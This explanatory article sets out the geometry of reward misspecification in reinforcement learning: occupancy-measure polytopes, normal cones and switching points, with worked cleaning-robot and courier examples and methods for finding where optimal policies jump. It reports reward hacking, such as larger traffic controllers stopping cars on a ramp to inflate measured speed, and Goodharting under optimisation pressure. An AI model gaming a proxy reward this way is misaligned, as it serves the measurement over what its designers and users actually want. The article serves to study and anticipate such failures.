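# How misspecified proxy rewards make optimal policies jump under constraints

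## Proxy rewards and the set of behaviours an agent can achieve

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to behave in ways that earn more of it. The reward that designers write down is usually a proxy for what they want, and an agent trained on a proxy can behave sensibly for a long time before its behaviour changes abruptly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained controllers for cars joining a highway and rewarded them for the average speed of the traffic. Smaller controllers merged the cars into the traffic, but larger ones stopped them on the ramp, which kept the highway fast and left the passengers stuck.

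These switches have a geometric explanation. In the simplest models, the behaviours an agent can achieve form a solid with flat faces and corners, and some corner always scores highest on the reward. A small change in the reward usually doesn't change which corner that is. Once the change is large enough, a different corner scores highest, and it may be far from the first.

### States, policies and two kinds of reward

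The standard model of an agent acting step by step is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a) that gives a number for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects, and an optimal policy is one with the highest return.

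The true reward captures what the designers want. They usually cannot train an agent on it, because it is too slow or expensive to measure or because nobody has managed to write it down. The agent instead learns to maximise a proxy reward. The proxy is misspecified if it ranks some pair of policies differently from the true reward. Adding 5 to every entry of the true reward, for example, does not produce a misspecified proxy, because every policy's return rises by the same amount.

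Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of misspecified proxy. A proxy can give the right concerns the wrong weights, for example by penalising hard acceleration too little. It can substitute one quantity for another, as when speed replaced commuting time in the ramp example. Or it can measure the right quantity in too few places, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

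For example, a cleaning robot might have two rooms, A and B. At each step it either cleans the room it is in or moves to the other one. It starts in either room with equal probability, and γ is 0.9. The true reward is 1 for each step of cleaning, in either room, and 0 for moving. The proxy reward is also 1 for cleaning A, but for cleaning B it is r, which is below 1 because the dirt sensor in B reads low.

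### The occupancy measure

A policy is an awkward object to do geometry with, because the return depends on its probabilities in a tangled way. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, work instead with its occupancy measure, the vector η of discounted frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state:

$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a \mid \pi)$$

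For the robot this vector has four entries, and they always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 discounted steps. (Some textbooks multiply everything by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to 1.) The robot has four deterministic policies:

| Policy | Clean A | Leave A | Clean B | Leave B | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean wherever it is | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 + 5r |
| Gather in A | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
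| Gather in B | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5r |
| Never clean | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The 9.5 in the second row is the average of 10 and 9. A robot that starts in A cleans there for all 10 discounted steps, while one that starts in B uses its first step to move to A and cleans for the remaining 9.

The return, η · R, is the sum over all states and actions of each frequency times the reward for that action in that state. Grouping the rewards by state and action instead of by time step leaves the total unchanged, but it makes the return a linear function of η. Doubling the share of discounted time spent on an activity doubles its contribution to the return.

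The return is not linear in the action probabilities. Suppose the robot always cleans in A and leaves B with probability q. It spends 5 discounted steps in B at q = 0, about 2.6 at q = 0.1, and 0.5 at q = 1, so raising q from 0 to 0.1 produces more than half of the total drop in time spent in B.

Nothing gets lost in the change of description. The formula for going back, in the lecture notes *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), divides each entry by the total for its state:

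$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\eta(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\eta(s,a')}$$

In a state that the policy never visits, the denominator is zero and any choice of action will do. Letting policies use memory does not enlarge the set of achievable occupancy measures. According to *Linear programming formulation* (2026), any policy, even a randomised one that depends on the whole history, has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state.

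### The achievable set and its corners

The achievable set is the set of all occupancy measures that some policy can reach. Not every list of non-negative numbers belongs to it. For example, the robot cannot spend 10 discounted steps in room A, because half the time it starts in B. Every vector in the set must satisfy a flow rule, which *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Liu and Li, 2026) recently stated: the discounted visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted arrivals from all states, including itself. For a robot that gathers in A, the discounted visits to A are 0.5 + 0.9 × (9.5 + 0.5) = 9.5, which matches the table.

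With that rule written as an equation, finding an optimal policy becomes a linear programme, which is the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. In the form given by Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook *Markov Decision Processes*, with μ for the distribution over starting states and P for the transition probabilities, it reads:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\eta(s,a)$$

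$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a}\eta(s',a)\;-\;\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\eta(s,a)\;=\;\mu(s')\quad\text{for every state } s'$$

$$\text{and}\quad \eta(s,a)\ge 0\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

*Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2012) traces the discounted version of this idea to D'Epenoux in 1960. The reward appears only in the first line. The lines below it describe the environment and don't depend on which reward the designers pick, so the proxy and the true reward are two linear functions on the same set.

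Linear equations and inequalities define a shape with flat faces. This shape is also bounded, because the entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), so it is a polytope, which in two dimensions is a polygon. Karwowski and colleagues note that it lies in a flat space whose dimension is the number of states times one less than the number of actions. The robot's set is therefore two-dimensional, even though each of its points has four coordinates. It is a four-sided figure whose corners are the four rows of the table.

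The corners are deterministic policies in general. The programme has one equation per state, and a corner can't have more positive entries than there are equations. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, each state needs at least one positive entry, so each gets exactly one, and the policy takes a single action there. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reaches the same conclusion using reward functions. Each corner is the unique best point for some reward function, and every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, so the corner must be a deterministic policy.

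Every other point is a weighted average of corners. To prove this, Karwowski and colleagues start with a randomised policy and pick a deterministic policy that uses only actions the randomised one uses. They then subtract the largest multiple of the deterministic policy's occupancy measure that leaves no entry of the randomised policy's measure negative. At least one entry drops to zero, and the remainder, scaled back up, is the occupancy measure of a policy with fewer options. They repeat this until no randomness is left. For example, a robot that flips a coin at every step has an occupancy measure with 2.5 in all four entries. Subtracting half the occupancy measure of "clean wherever it is" leaves half that of "never clean".

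A weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers it averages, so the highest return occurs at a corner. If two corners tie for the highest return, every mixture of them is also optimal. There can be far too many corners to list, since 100 states with 4 actions each give 4^100 deterministic policies, a 61-digit number. But the linear programme for the same problem has only 400 unknowns and 100 equations.

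The match between corners and deterministic policies holds for finite problems with discounting, but it can fail when the objective is long-run average reward. Kallenberg gives a three-state example in which a corner of the average-reward programme corresponds to a policy that randomises.

Designers usually care about a few measured outcomes, such as average speed and total delay, rather than thousands of separate frequencies. If the reward depends only on those outcomes, we can describe each policy by its expected totals for them. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) shows that, for problems with a fixed number of steps, the set of these expected totals is also a polytope, and deterministic policies reach all its corners. The achievable set can therefore mean either the set of occupancy measures or the lower-dimensional set of expected totals, which can be plotted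 in two dimensions when there are two outcomes.

### What counts as a constraint

In this geometry, a constraint is anything that shapes the achievable set. Some constraints are rules that somebody imposed, but most of the shaping comes from the environment. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the flow equations as constraints that keep an occupancy measure consistent with the transition probabilities. For example, if the door between the robot's rooms lets the robot through on only half its attempts, the most discounted time it can spend in A drops from 9.5 to about 9.1. This moves one corner of the achievable set without changing the reward.

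Limits on resources and ability also restrict the achievable set. An energy budget adds one more linear inequality. A robot that cannot tell the rooms apart has to use the same action probabilities in both, which leaves it a thin slice of the full polytope. The policies that a particular neural network can represent need not form a polytope. Pan and colleagues define an agent's optimisation power as the "effective search space of policies" it has access to, which is close to an achievable set that accounts for the agent's own limits.

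Rules imposed by the designer cut pieces off. Let r be 0.8, so that gathering in A is the proxy's favourite, and require the robot to spend at least 3 of its 10 discounted steps in B. The old best corner is now out of bounds. The new one lies partway along the edge between "gather in A" and "clean wherever it is", and to sit there the robot must leave B with a probability of about 7% at each step. The count used above explains the randomness, since one extra constraint allows one extra positive entry. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves a matching result for long-run average reward: with K added constraints, an optimal policy never needs to randomise in more than K states. (The proof assumes that every deterministic policy leads to a single recurring group of states.)

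### Three changes that can end in a sudden switch

**The proxy moves away from the true reward.** The achievable set stays fixed, but the direction in which the proxy increases turns. Suppose r decreases from 1, where the proxy equals the true reward. At r = 0.95 the proxy is already misspecified, because it prefers gathering in A to gathering in B while the true reward ranks them equal, but the robot's best policy is still to clean wherever it is. At r = 0.9 the proxy returns of "clean wherever it is" and "gather in A" tie at 9.5, and below that the robot abandons room B. Its discounted time there falls from 5 steps to 0.5, and its true return falls from 10 to 9.5. A proxy at which two different policies tie for best is a switching point. A change of policy is a jump if it does not shrink to zero as the change that caused it shrinks to zero. This one is a jump because moving r from 0.901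 to 0.899 has the same effect as moving it from 0.95 to 0.85.

**Training optimises a fixed proxy harder.** In this case only the trained policy changes, while the reward and the achievable set stay fixed. Karwowski and colleagues measure optimisation pressure on a scale from the uniformly random policy to the proxy's optimum. Suppose r is 0.8 and the robot starts by choosing its actions with coin flips, then always moves through the achievable set in the direction that raises proxy return fastest. True return climbs from 5 to about 9.94. The policy then reaches an edge of the set and follows it to "gather in A", while true return falls to 9.5. The proxy's optimum was in that corner from the start, so the path bends rather than jumps, though someone who looks at only a few checkpoints may not see the difference.

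Goodhart's law concerns this change. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart as saying that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For a trained agent, the law predicts that true return will first rise and then fall as training optimises the proxy harder, a pattern known as Goodharting.

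**The achievable set grows.** A bigger network, finer control or better sensors let an agent do new things, one of which may earn more proxy reward than anything it could do before. In the sticking-door example, with r still at 0.8, the trip out of B loses more proxy reward than it gains while the robot gets through on fewer than four attempts in nine, so the robot cleans wherever it is. When its skill with the door improves smoothly past four in nine, the best policy under the proxy becomes to gather in A. The proxy is as wrong as it was before, but the robot now has the skill to exploit the error, so discounted time in B drops at once from 5 steps to 1, and true return from 10 to 9.

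The cars on the ramp look like this last case, since the proxy stayed the same while the controllers grew. But Pan and colleagues use "optimisation power" to cover training steps as well as model size, action space and observation space, so the term includes both harder training and a larger set of achievable behaviours. Varying model size alone does not separate the two, because a larger network can represent more policies and may also get closer to the optimum among those a smaller network could represent.

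## How to find where the optimal policy changes

The cleaning robot abandoned room B at r = 0.9 because two policies had the same proxy return there. Every switching point is a tie of this kind, so we can find them by solving equations:

1. List the policies that could be best for some version of the proxy.
2. Write the proxy return of each one as a function of the weights in the reward.
3. Solve for the weights at which two returns are equal, and discard any tie where a third policy scores higher.

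The first step becomes very hard in large problems, but a small example shows how all three work.

### A courier with five ways of working

A courier agent gets one score for speed and one for care. The true return is speed + care. The proxy is speed + w × care, so it matches the true return at w = 1 and undervalues care when w is lower. The agent can follow one of five basic policies or mix them, for example by picking one at random each morning.

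| Way of working | Speed | Care | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guard the parcels | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9w |
| A | 4 | 9 | 13 | 4 + 9w |
| B | 8 | 6 | 14 | 8 + 6w |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Two of the five policies can be ruled out because C scores 10 more than idling whatever w is, and A scores 4 more than guarding the parcels. Mixtures need no separate treatment, because a mixture can't score higher than the best policy in it.

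That leaves three possible ties. A and B tie when 4 + 9w = 8 + 6w, which gives w = 4/3. B and C tie when 8 + 6w = 10, which gives w = 1/3. A and C tie at w = 2/3, where both score 10, but B scores 12 there, so the best policy doesn't change. The courier therefore has two switching points. C is best when w is below 1/3, B is best between 1/3 and 4/3, and A is best above 4/3.

| w | A | B | C | Best under the proxy | Its true return |
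|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 20 | 10 | A | 13 |
| 1.34 | 16.06 | 16.04 | 10 | A | 13 |
| 1 | 13 | 14 | 10 | B | 14 |
| 0.66 | 9.94 | 11.96 | 10 | B | 14 |
| 0.34 | 7.06 | 10.04 | 10 | B | 14 |
| 0.33 | 6.97 | 9.98 | 10 | C | 10 |
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | C | 10 |

Cutting w from 1 to 0.34 removes about two-thirds of the weight on care but doesn't change the true return. Cutting w from 0.34 to 0.33 lowers the true return by 4, the difference between the true returns of B and C.

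The discarded tie at w = 2/3 is still useful to a designer. Below this value, the proxy ranks C above A, although A's true return is higher by 3. Someone who compared the proxy's rankings of pairs of behaviours with their own could notice this error at w = 0.66, long before it affects what an optimal agent does.

The list for step 1 needs only the policies that are best for some weights. A sixth way of working with scores of (6, 7) would be faster than A and more careful than B, and no other single policy on the list would be at least as good on both scores. But it beats A only when w is below 1 and beats B only when w is above 2, so no value of w makes it best and the list can leave it out. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) describe a mine owner with the same problem in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. The owner wants to dig at a site with some of each of two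 minerals, but a weighted sum of the two quantities may always favour one of the richer single-mineral sites.

### Why the proxy return gives so little warning

The best achievable proxy return, as a function of w, is the largest of the three formulas:

$$V^*(w)=\max\{\,10,\;\; 8+6w,\;\; 4+9w\,\}$$

Each policy's value is a straight line when plotted against w, and V* is the highest of these lines at each w. V* is flat up to w = 1/3, rises with slope 6 up to w = 4/3, and then rises with slope 9. Roijers and colleagues call this curve the upper surface and note that it is piecewise linear and convex for any set of policies scored by a weighted sum.

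The function is continuous because the two lines meet at the tie. It is also convex. At the weight halfway between any two weights, each policy's return is the average of its returns at those two weights, and neither of those returns can exceed the best return at the same weight. So the best return at the halfway weight is at most the average of the best returns at the two weights.

The optimal policy jumps as w changes. When w falls from 0.34 to 0.33, the best proxy return falls by only 0.04, from 10.04 to 10, but care falls from 6 to 0 and speed rises from 8 to 10. A plot of the best proxy return against w shows only a slight bend where the policy jumps.

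Each policy's line has a slope equal to its care score, so the slope of V* at any w is the care score of the best policy there. A bend where the slope changes from 6 to 0 means that care has dropped by 6. Because V* is convex, its slope never falls as w rises, so putting more weight on care can't make the optimal courier less careful. A designer who has only the optimal returns at several weights can therefore estimate where the behaviour changed and by how much.

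At w = 1/3, B, C and every mixture of them earn a proxy return of 10, and their true returns range from 10 to 14. An exact optimiser switches between B and C at this point, but an agent trained to within 1% of the best proxy return could end up with either policy for any w between about 0.317 and 0.35.

### Normal cones

With one weight, the possible proxies lie along a line and the switching points divide it into intervals. With a whole reward function to choose, the intervals become cones. The normal cone of a corner η is the set of all reward functions for which that corner is best:

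$$N(\eta)=\{\,R \;:\; R\cdot\eta \,\ge\, R\cdot\eta' \;\text{ for every achievable } \eta'\,\}$$

It is a cone because multiplying R by a positive number scales both sides of the inequality equally. The best policy therefore depends only on the direction of R.

The courier's cones can be drawn in a plane with speed on the horizontal axis and care on the vertical axis. The proxy speed + w × care points in the direction (1, w), at an angle of arctan(w) above the horizontal. B's cone runs from 18.4° to 53.1°, the angles for w = 1/3 and w = 4/3, and contains the true reward at 45°. C's cone runs from 18.4° down to −90°, so it includes rewards that penalise care. A's cone runs from 53.1° to 90°. The cones for guarding the parcels and idling fill the remaining two quarters of the circle, where the reward penalises speed.

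Each boundary between cones is perpendicular to an edge of the achievable set. For example, the edge from B to C goes 2 units towards speed and 6 away from care, and the direction perpendicular to it is (3, 1), at 18.4°. When the reward points in that direction, moving along the edge doesn't change the return, so B and C tie.

The width of a corner's cone is 180° minus the interior angle of the achievable set at that corner, so sharper corners have wider cones. The interior angle is 145.3° at B, which leaves a cone only 34.7° wide. At C the interior angle is 71.6° and the cone is 108.4° wide. Because a blunt corner like B is optimal for only a narrow range of reward directions, a small error in the reward's direction can make a different corner optimal.

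In any finite problem, the cones tile the space of rewards, covering it completely and overlapping only at their boundaries. They leave no gaps because every reward function has at least one best corner. If some reward lay strictly inside the cones of two different corners, the corners would tie for that reward and for every reward near it. The difference between their returns is a linear function of the reward, so if it were zero throughout a small region, it would be zero everywhere. The two corners would then have identical occupancy measures, so they would be the same corner.

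A finite decision process therefore has a best policy that stays the same throughout each cone and changes only where the reward crosses a boundary. A reward picked at random almost never lies exactly on a boundary, but a designer who keeps adjusting a reward in one direction can easily cross one. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) makes a similar claim about a wider class of problems. It describes the optimal policy as piecewise continuous in the reward, "with sparse discontinuities", and says that exceptions can be contrived but did not appear in its experiments. In its example, an agent on a grid receives a reward of c times its horizontal position x, so it should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. The policy switches at c = 0, where the reward vanishes and every policy ties, whereas at the courier's switching points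 only two corners and their mixtures tie.

The courier's angles depend on the units of the scores. If the firm counted care in half-points, the care scores would double and the true reward would become speed + 0.5 × care. The true reward would then lie at 26.6° and the boundary with C at 9.5°, so the gap between them would shrink from 26.6° to 17.1°, even though nothing about the courier had changed. These angles can also differ from the projected angles between reward functions, which compare vectors listing the reward for every state and action, after removing the parts that cannot affect how policies rank. The two kinds of angle agree in general only if the projected vectors for speed and care have equal length and are at right angles.

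### A two-state example

Unlike the courier example, which has scores but no states, Karwowski and colleagues' small example is a full decision process. It has two states, S0 and S1, and two actions, a0 and a1. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent is equally likely to start in either state. R0 is the true reward, and R1 and R2 are proxies.

| Reward | a0 in S0 | a1 in S0 | a0 in S1 | a1 in S1 |
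|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 (true) | 0.170 | 0.228 | 0.538 | 0.064 |
| R1 | 0.248 | 0.196 | 0.467 | 0.089 |
| R2 | 0.325 | 0.165 | 0.396 | 0.114 |

The paper's text describes R1 as farther from R0 than R2 is, but the tables show the reverse. Up to rounding, each entry of R1 is the average of the corresponding entries of R0 and R2, so R1 is halfway between them.

Along that line, the problem has the same form as the courier's. The proxy is (1 − t) × R0 + t × R2, so a policy's return under it is (1 − t) times its return under R0 plus t times its return under R2. Those two returns take the place of speed and care. This works for any pair of reward functions, so a designer who has an old reward and a new one can calculate each candidate policy's return under both, then solve for the values of t between 0 and 1 at which policies tie.

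To do this here, we need the transition probabilities. The numbers in the published diagram fit a process in which a0 keeps the agent where it is nine times in ten and a1 moves it out of S0 half the time. With those probabilities, the best policy under the true reward takes a1 in S0, which gets the agent to S1 quickly, and a0 in S1, which keeps it there. Its rival takes a0 in both states. (The two policies that take a1 in S1 are never best on this line, because they give up most of the reward there and make S1 harder to stay in.)

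| Policy | Return under R0 | Return under R2 | Discounted time in S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 in S0, a0 in S1 | 4.702 | 3.455 | 7.8 |
| a0 in both states | 3.540 | 3.605 | 5.0 |

The two policies' returns are 4.702 − 1.247t and 3.540 + 0.065t, which are equal at t ≈ 0.89. At R1, where t = 0.5, the first policy still has the higher return, 4.08 compared with 3.57, so a proxy halfway to R2 has the same optimal policy as the true reward. At R2, where t = 1, the second policy is optimal, and the true return drops from 4.70 to 3.54.

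The same example appears in a plot of training runs inside the achievable set, which for this problem is two-dimensional. The caption explains that once the distance between the rewards passes a critical threshold, the policy "snaps to a different endpoint". The endpoints are corners, and the threshold is where the proxy leaves one normal cone and enters another. (The path that training takes to a corner is a separate matter.)

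In their larger experiments, Karwowski and colleagues tried ten proxies on each line between two rewards. Ten evenly spaced proxies would place this switch somewhere between t = 0.78 and t = 0.89. Sampling can also miss two switches close together, as when a policy is best only from t = 0.80 to t = 0.85. Solving for ties doesn't miss them if the list of policies is complete.

### Following one policy until it stops being best

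Most decision processes have too many deterministic policies to list. But we can check whether a policy is optimal without comparing it with all the others. It is optimal if taking a different action once in any state, and then following the policy, never raises the return from that state. With 100 states and 4 actions, this takes 300 comparisons.

For the cleaning robot, two inequalities are enough. Under "clean wherever it is", a robot in B expects a proxy return of 10r. If it leaves once and then cleans A from then on, it expects 0.9 × 10 = 9, so leaving is better when r is below 0.9. A robot in A expects 10 from staying and 0.9 × 10r = 9r from moving, so moving is better when r is above 10/9. The policy is therefore optimal for r between 0.9 and about 1.11. These two inequalities describe the policy's normal cone along this line, so we don't need to compute the returns of the other three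 policies.

Parametric linear programming turns this check into a search. It solves a linear programme for a whole range of objectives instead of one, and for a reward with a single adjustable weight it works as follows:

1. Find the optimal policy at the starting weight.
2. Write each of the one-step comparisons as a linear function of the weight.
3. Find the nearest weight at which one of them reaches a tie. That is the next switching point.
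4. Change the action that tied, and repeat from the new policy.

For the robot, as r falls from 1, the first tie occurs in room B at r = 0.9. Changing the action there gives the policy "gather in A". Repeating the comparisons for this policy shows that it stays optimal for every lower r, so the search ends.

Each step follows an edge of the polytope from one corner to the next. Changing one action in one state can change where the agent spends the rest of its time. For example, the robot abandons the room when it changes only what it does in B.

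These switching points don't depend on the starting probabilities, as long as the agent has some chance of starting in every state. An optimal policy is then best from every state, so changing those probabilities moves the corners of the achievable set but doesn't change the rewards at which policies tie. If the robot started in A nine times out of ten, it would still abandon B at r = 0.9, although its discounted time in B would fall from 1 step to 0.1. Roijers and colleagues warn that the starting distribution can affect which policies a designer needs to keep. This can happen when the agent never starts in some states. For example, if the robot always starts in A, "clean wherever it is" and "gather in A" are indistinguishable.

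Parametric linear programming needs the transition probabilities and a problem small enough to solve exactly. The total computation depends on how many switching points lie on the chosen line, which we usually don't know in advance. Finding the first one in each direction takes much less, and often a designer needs only those points to know how wrong a weight can be before the optimal policy changes.

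### Convex coverage sets

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents that balance several scores, look for the same ties for a different reason. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that has to weigh delays against pollution when the price of pollution credits changes daily. Planning again every day may take too long, so the planners can instead prepare a convex coverage set, which is a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every possible price, and pick from it each morning. Someone judging a reward function can replace the prices with possible errors in the weights, and the set then shows every behaviour those errors could produce.

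A coverage set can be small even when there are many policies. If we count mixtures, the courier has infinitely many policies, and infinitely many are optimal at a tie, but A, B and C include an optimal policy for every choice of positive weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that convex coverage sets in particular can be much smaller than the set of all policies that are optimal for some weights.

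Training an agent at many different weights may not find an optimal policy for every weight. In 2014 Roijers and colleagues pointed out that there are infinitely many weights, and that guaranteeing a complete set of policies from a finite number of runs would be "a nontrivial result". Optimistic linear support, which *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes and combines with deep learning, builds the set by solving a series of ordinary single-reward problems. It chooses the weights for each problem from the corner weights, where policies it has already found tie for best.

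On the courier's problem, without a list of the five ways of working, the search would go like this:

- Solving at w = 0 gives C, and solving at a very large w, such as 100, gives A.
- A and C tie at w = 2/3 with a return of 10. Solving there gives B, which scores 12.
- B ties with C at w = 1/3 and with A at w = 4/3. Solving at each of these finds nothing better than the tie, so both are switching points.

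The search takes five runs. With one weight to vary and an exact solver, each run either finds a new policy or confirms a switching point, so a problem with k policies in its coverage set takes 2k − 1 runs. (The published method uses weights that add up to 1, which turns w = 1/3 into 0.75 on speed and 0.25 on care.)

The search can stop after those five runs because the best return is convex in w. Between w = 0 and w = 1/3, the best return can't rise above the straight line joining its values at the two ends. C's return is that line, so no other policy can beat C on that interval. The same argument covers the other intervals.

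When several ties remain to be checked, the method starts with the one where a new policy could improve the return most, by an optimistic estimate. *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a theorem that the largest possible improvement is always at a corner weight. This also follows from convexity. Between two neighbouring corner weights, the best return found so far changes linearly and the true best return is convex, so the gap between the two returns is largest at one of the ends. The paper applies the idea to already demonstrated behaviours. Similarly, a designer with a few trained agents can calculate the weights where they tie and train the next agent at one of them.

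With three or more scores, there are two or more weights to vary, and the switching points form lines or surfaces. A corner weight is then a point where several of these meet and three or more policies tie. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses a deep-learning version of the method to train controllers for an electricity grid, and takes the next weights to try from the points where the best-return surface changes slope.

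Another approach solves for all the weights at once. Convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan proposed in 2008, stores a set of score vectors for each action in each state instead of a single value. Each vector belongs to a policy that is best for some weights, and the method updates the whole set at every step. The sets can become very large. Roijers and colleagues report that in a learning version of this approach, the number of vectors is prone to grow without limit, so its designers discard vectors that add little. Discarding them saves memory but can remove a policy that is best over only a narrow range of weights.

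None of these methods avoids the exponential number of policies in the worst case. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that its search through corner weights finishes after a finite number of steps, but doesn't guarantee that it finishes quickly. The bound comes from a polyhedron built from all the deterministic policies, and in the worst case the search tests every corner weight.

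A more immediate problem is that imperfect training can miss a policy. If the run at w = 2/3 had failed to find B, the search would have reported a single switching point at 2/3, between A and C. But B is best there, and the agent doesn't switch to C until w falls to 1/3. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the true coverage set is unknown in reinforcement learning, and that there is no available upper bound on the approximation quality of deep Q-learning (a standard way to train a neural network to estimate returns). For large trained agents, switching points from these methods are therefore estimates. Repeating the run at each reported tie with different random seeds can catch a missed policy and takes little extra compute.

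### When the environment changes instead of the reward

A change in the achievable set can also change the optimal policy. Ingebrand and colleagues describe an agent that can cross a treadmill for a reward of 10 or turn back for a reward of 1. The agent should cross if it can outrun the treadmill, so the optimal policy changes at the point where the agent and the treadmill move at the same speed.

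Solving for ties still works in such cases, but returns are usually no longer linear in the thing that changes. When the robot's door lets it through with probability p, the proxy return of starting in B and leaving for A is 9p/(0.1 + 0.9p). Cleaning B forever returns 8 when r = 0.8, and setting the two equal gives p = 4/9, the threshold in the sticking-door example. But the best return need not be convex in p, so testing only at the ties among known policies could miss a policy that is best somewhere in between. To predict how an agent will behave as its abilities improve, a designer has to search the range of abilities more densely or compare all the candidate policies directly.

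## How to tell whether the change will be abrupt

Solving for ties shows where the optimal policy changes, but not by how much. At w = 1/3, the courier's care score drops by 6, however small the cut in w. A courier that could fine-tune its pace might give up care gradually. Whether the change is abrupt or gradual depends on whether the best option is unique and on the shape of the achievable set.

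### Berge's maximum theorem

The mathematician Claude Berge proved the general result in 1959. Suppose an agent picks the best option from a closed and bounded set, and each option's score changes continuously with some parameter, such as a weight in the reward. The set may change with the parameter too, as long as it does so continuously. Then:

- The best achievable score changes continuously.
- The set of best options is upper hemicontinuous. This means that if the best options at a series of parameter values approach a limit, the limit is a best option at the limiting parameter value.

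For the courier, C is best at every w just below 1/3 and B is best at every w just above it, so they must tie for best at w = 1/3. A policy that scores clearly worse there can't become optimal after a tiny change in w. A, for example, scores 7 at w = 1/3, while B and C score 10.

But the set of best options can suddenly shrink. At w = 1/3 it contains B, C and all their mixtures, and even the slightest change in w leaves only B or only C. Lower hemicontinuity would prevent this, because it requires every best option to have best options close to it after a small enough change. Berge's theorem doesn't guarantee this property, and it fails where the courier's best options tie.

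If the set of options changes discontinuously, the best return can jump as well. For the cleaning robot with r = 0.8 and a locked door between the rooms, the best proxy return is 9, the average of 10 for starting in A and 8 for starting in B. Unlocking the door immediately raises it to 9.5, so the change would be visible in a plot of the return.

### Stable values, unstable policies

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) applies Berge's theorem to reward functions. Its argument goes from the reward to the optimal action values, then to the set of best actions, and finally to a policy. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

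Action values respond to the reward in a controlled way. If no entry of the reward changes by more than ε, no optimal action value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). To see why, let D be the largest change in any action value. The immediate reward accounts for at most ε of it, and everything after the first step for at most γD. So D ≤ ε + γD, which rearranges to

$$\lVert Q^*_{R_1}-Q^*_{R_2}\rVert_\infty \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert R_1-R_2\rVert_\infty$$

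where the double bars stand for the largest difference in any entry. Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity with constant 1/(1 − γ). The constant is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

A designer can turn this bound into a safety margin. The action gap in a state is the difference in value between the best action and the second-best. With γ = 0.9, a reward change of ε can lower one value by 10ε and raise the other by 10ε, so the best action stays the same as long as the gap is more than 20ε. At r = 1 the robot's gap is 1 in both rooms, because cleaning is worth 10 and leaving is worth 9. Its policy therefore stays optimal if every reward changes by less than 0.05. If only r changes, it has to fall by 0.1 before the policy switches, but a margin wider than 0.05 wouldn't hold for every combination of reward changes. For example, if cleaning A earned 1.05, cleaning B earned 0.95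 and leaving B earned 0.05, staying in B and leaving it would tie at 9.5.

Xu proves that the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward if every state has a unique optimal action under the current reward and all nearby ones. Uniqueness under the current reward alone is enough, because upper hemicontinuity makes the optimal actions for nearby rewards approach the unique optimal action there. With finitely many states and actions, such a reward lies in the interior of a normal cone, so small changes to it leave the optimal policy unchanged.

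*Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) extends this to environments whose transition probabilities change along with the rewards. It shows that the optimal policy stays the same under small changes if the smallest action gap in any state is safely above zero. Its bound on how fast the action values move contains 1/(1 − γ) for changes in the reward but 1/(1 − γ)² for changes in the transitions. A given action gap may therefore offer much less protection against changes in the transitions than against changes in the reward, especially for agents that plan far ahead (γ close to 1).

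When actions tie, the policy can jump. Suppose finitely many actions, at least two, tie for best in some state. Xu proves that any rule that picks one deterministic optimal policy for each reward is then discontinuous at that reward. The proof works backwards. Instead of changing the reward and calculating what happens to the action values, it chooses new action values and solves for the reward that produces them:

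$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation, which splits an action's value into its immediate reward and the discounted value of acting optimally from the next state, solved for the reward. At r = 0.9, cleaning B and leaving B both have a value of 9. To break the tie in favour of leaving, we can raise the value of leaving by 0.01 and solve for the four rewards:

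| | Clean A | Leave A | Clean B | Leave B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the tie | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
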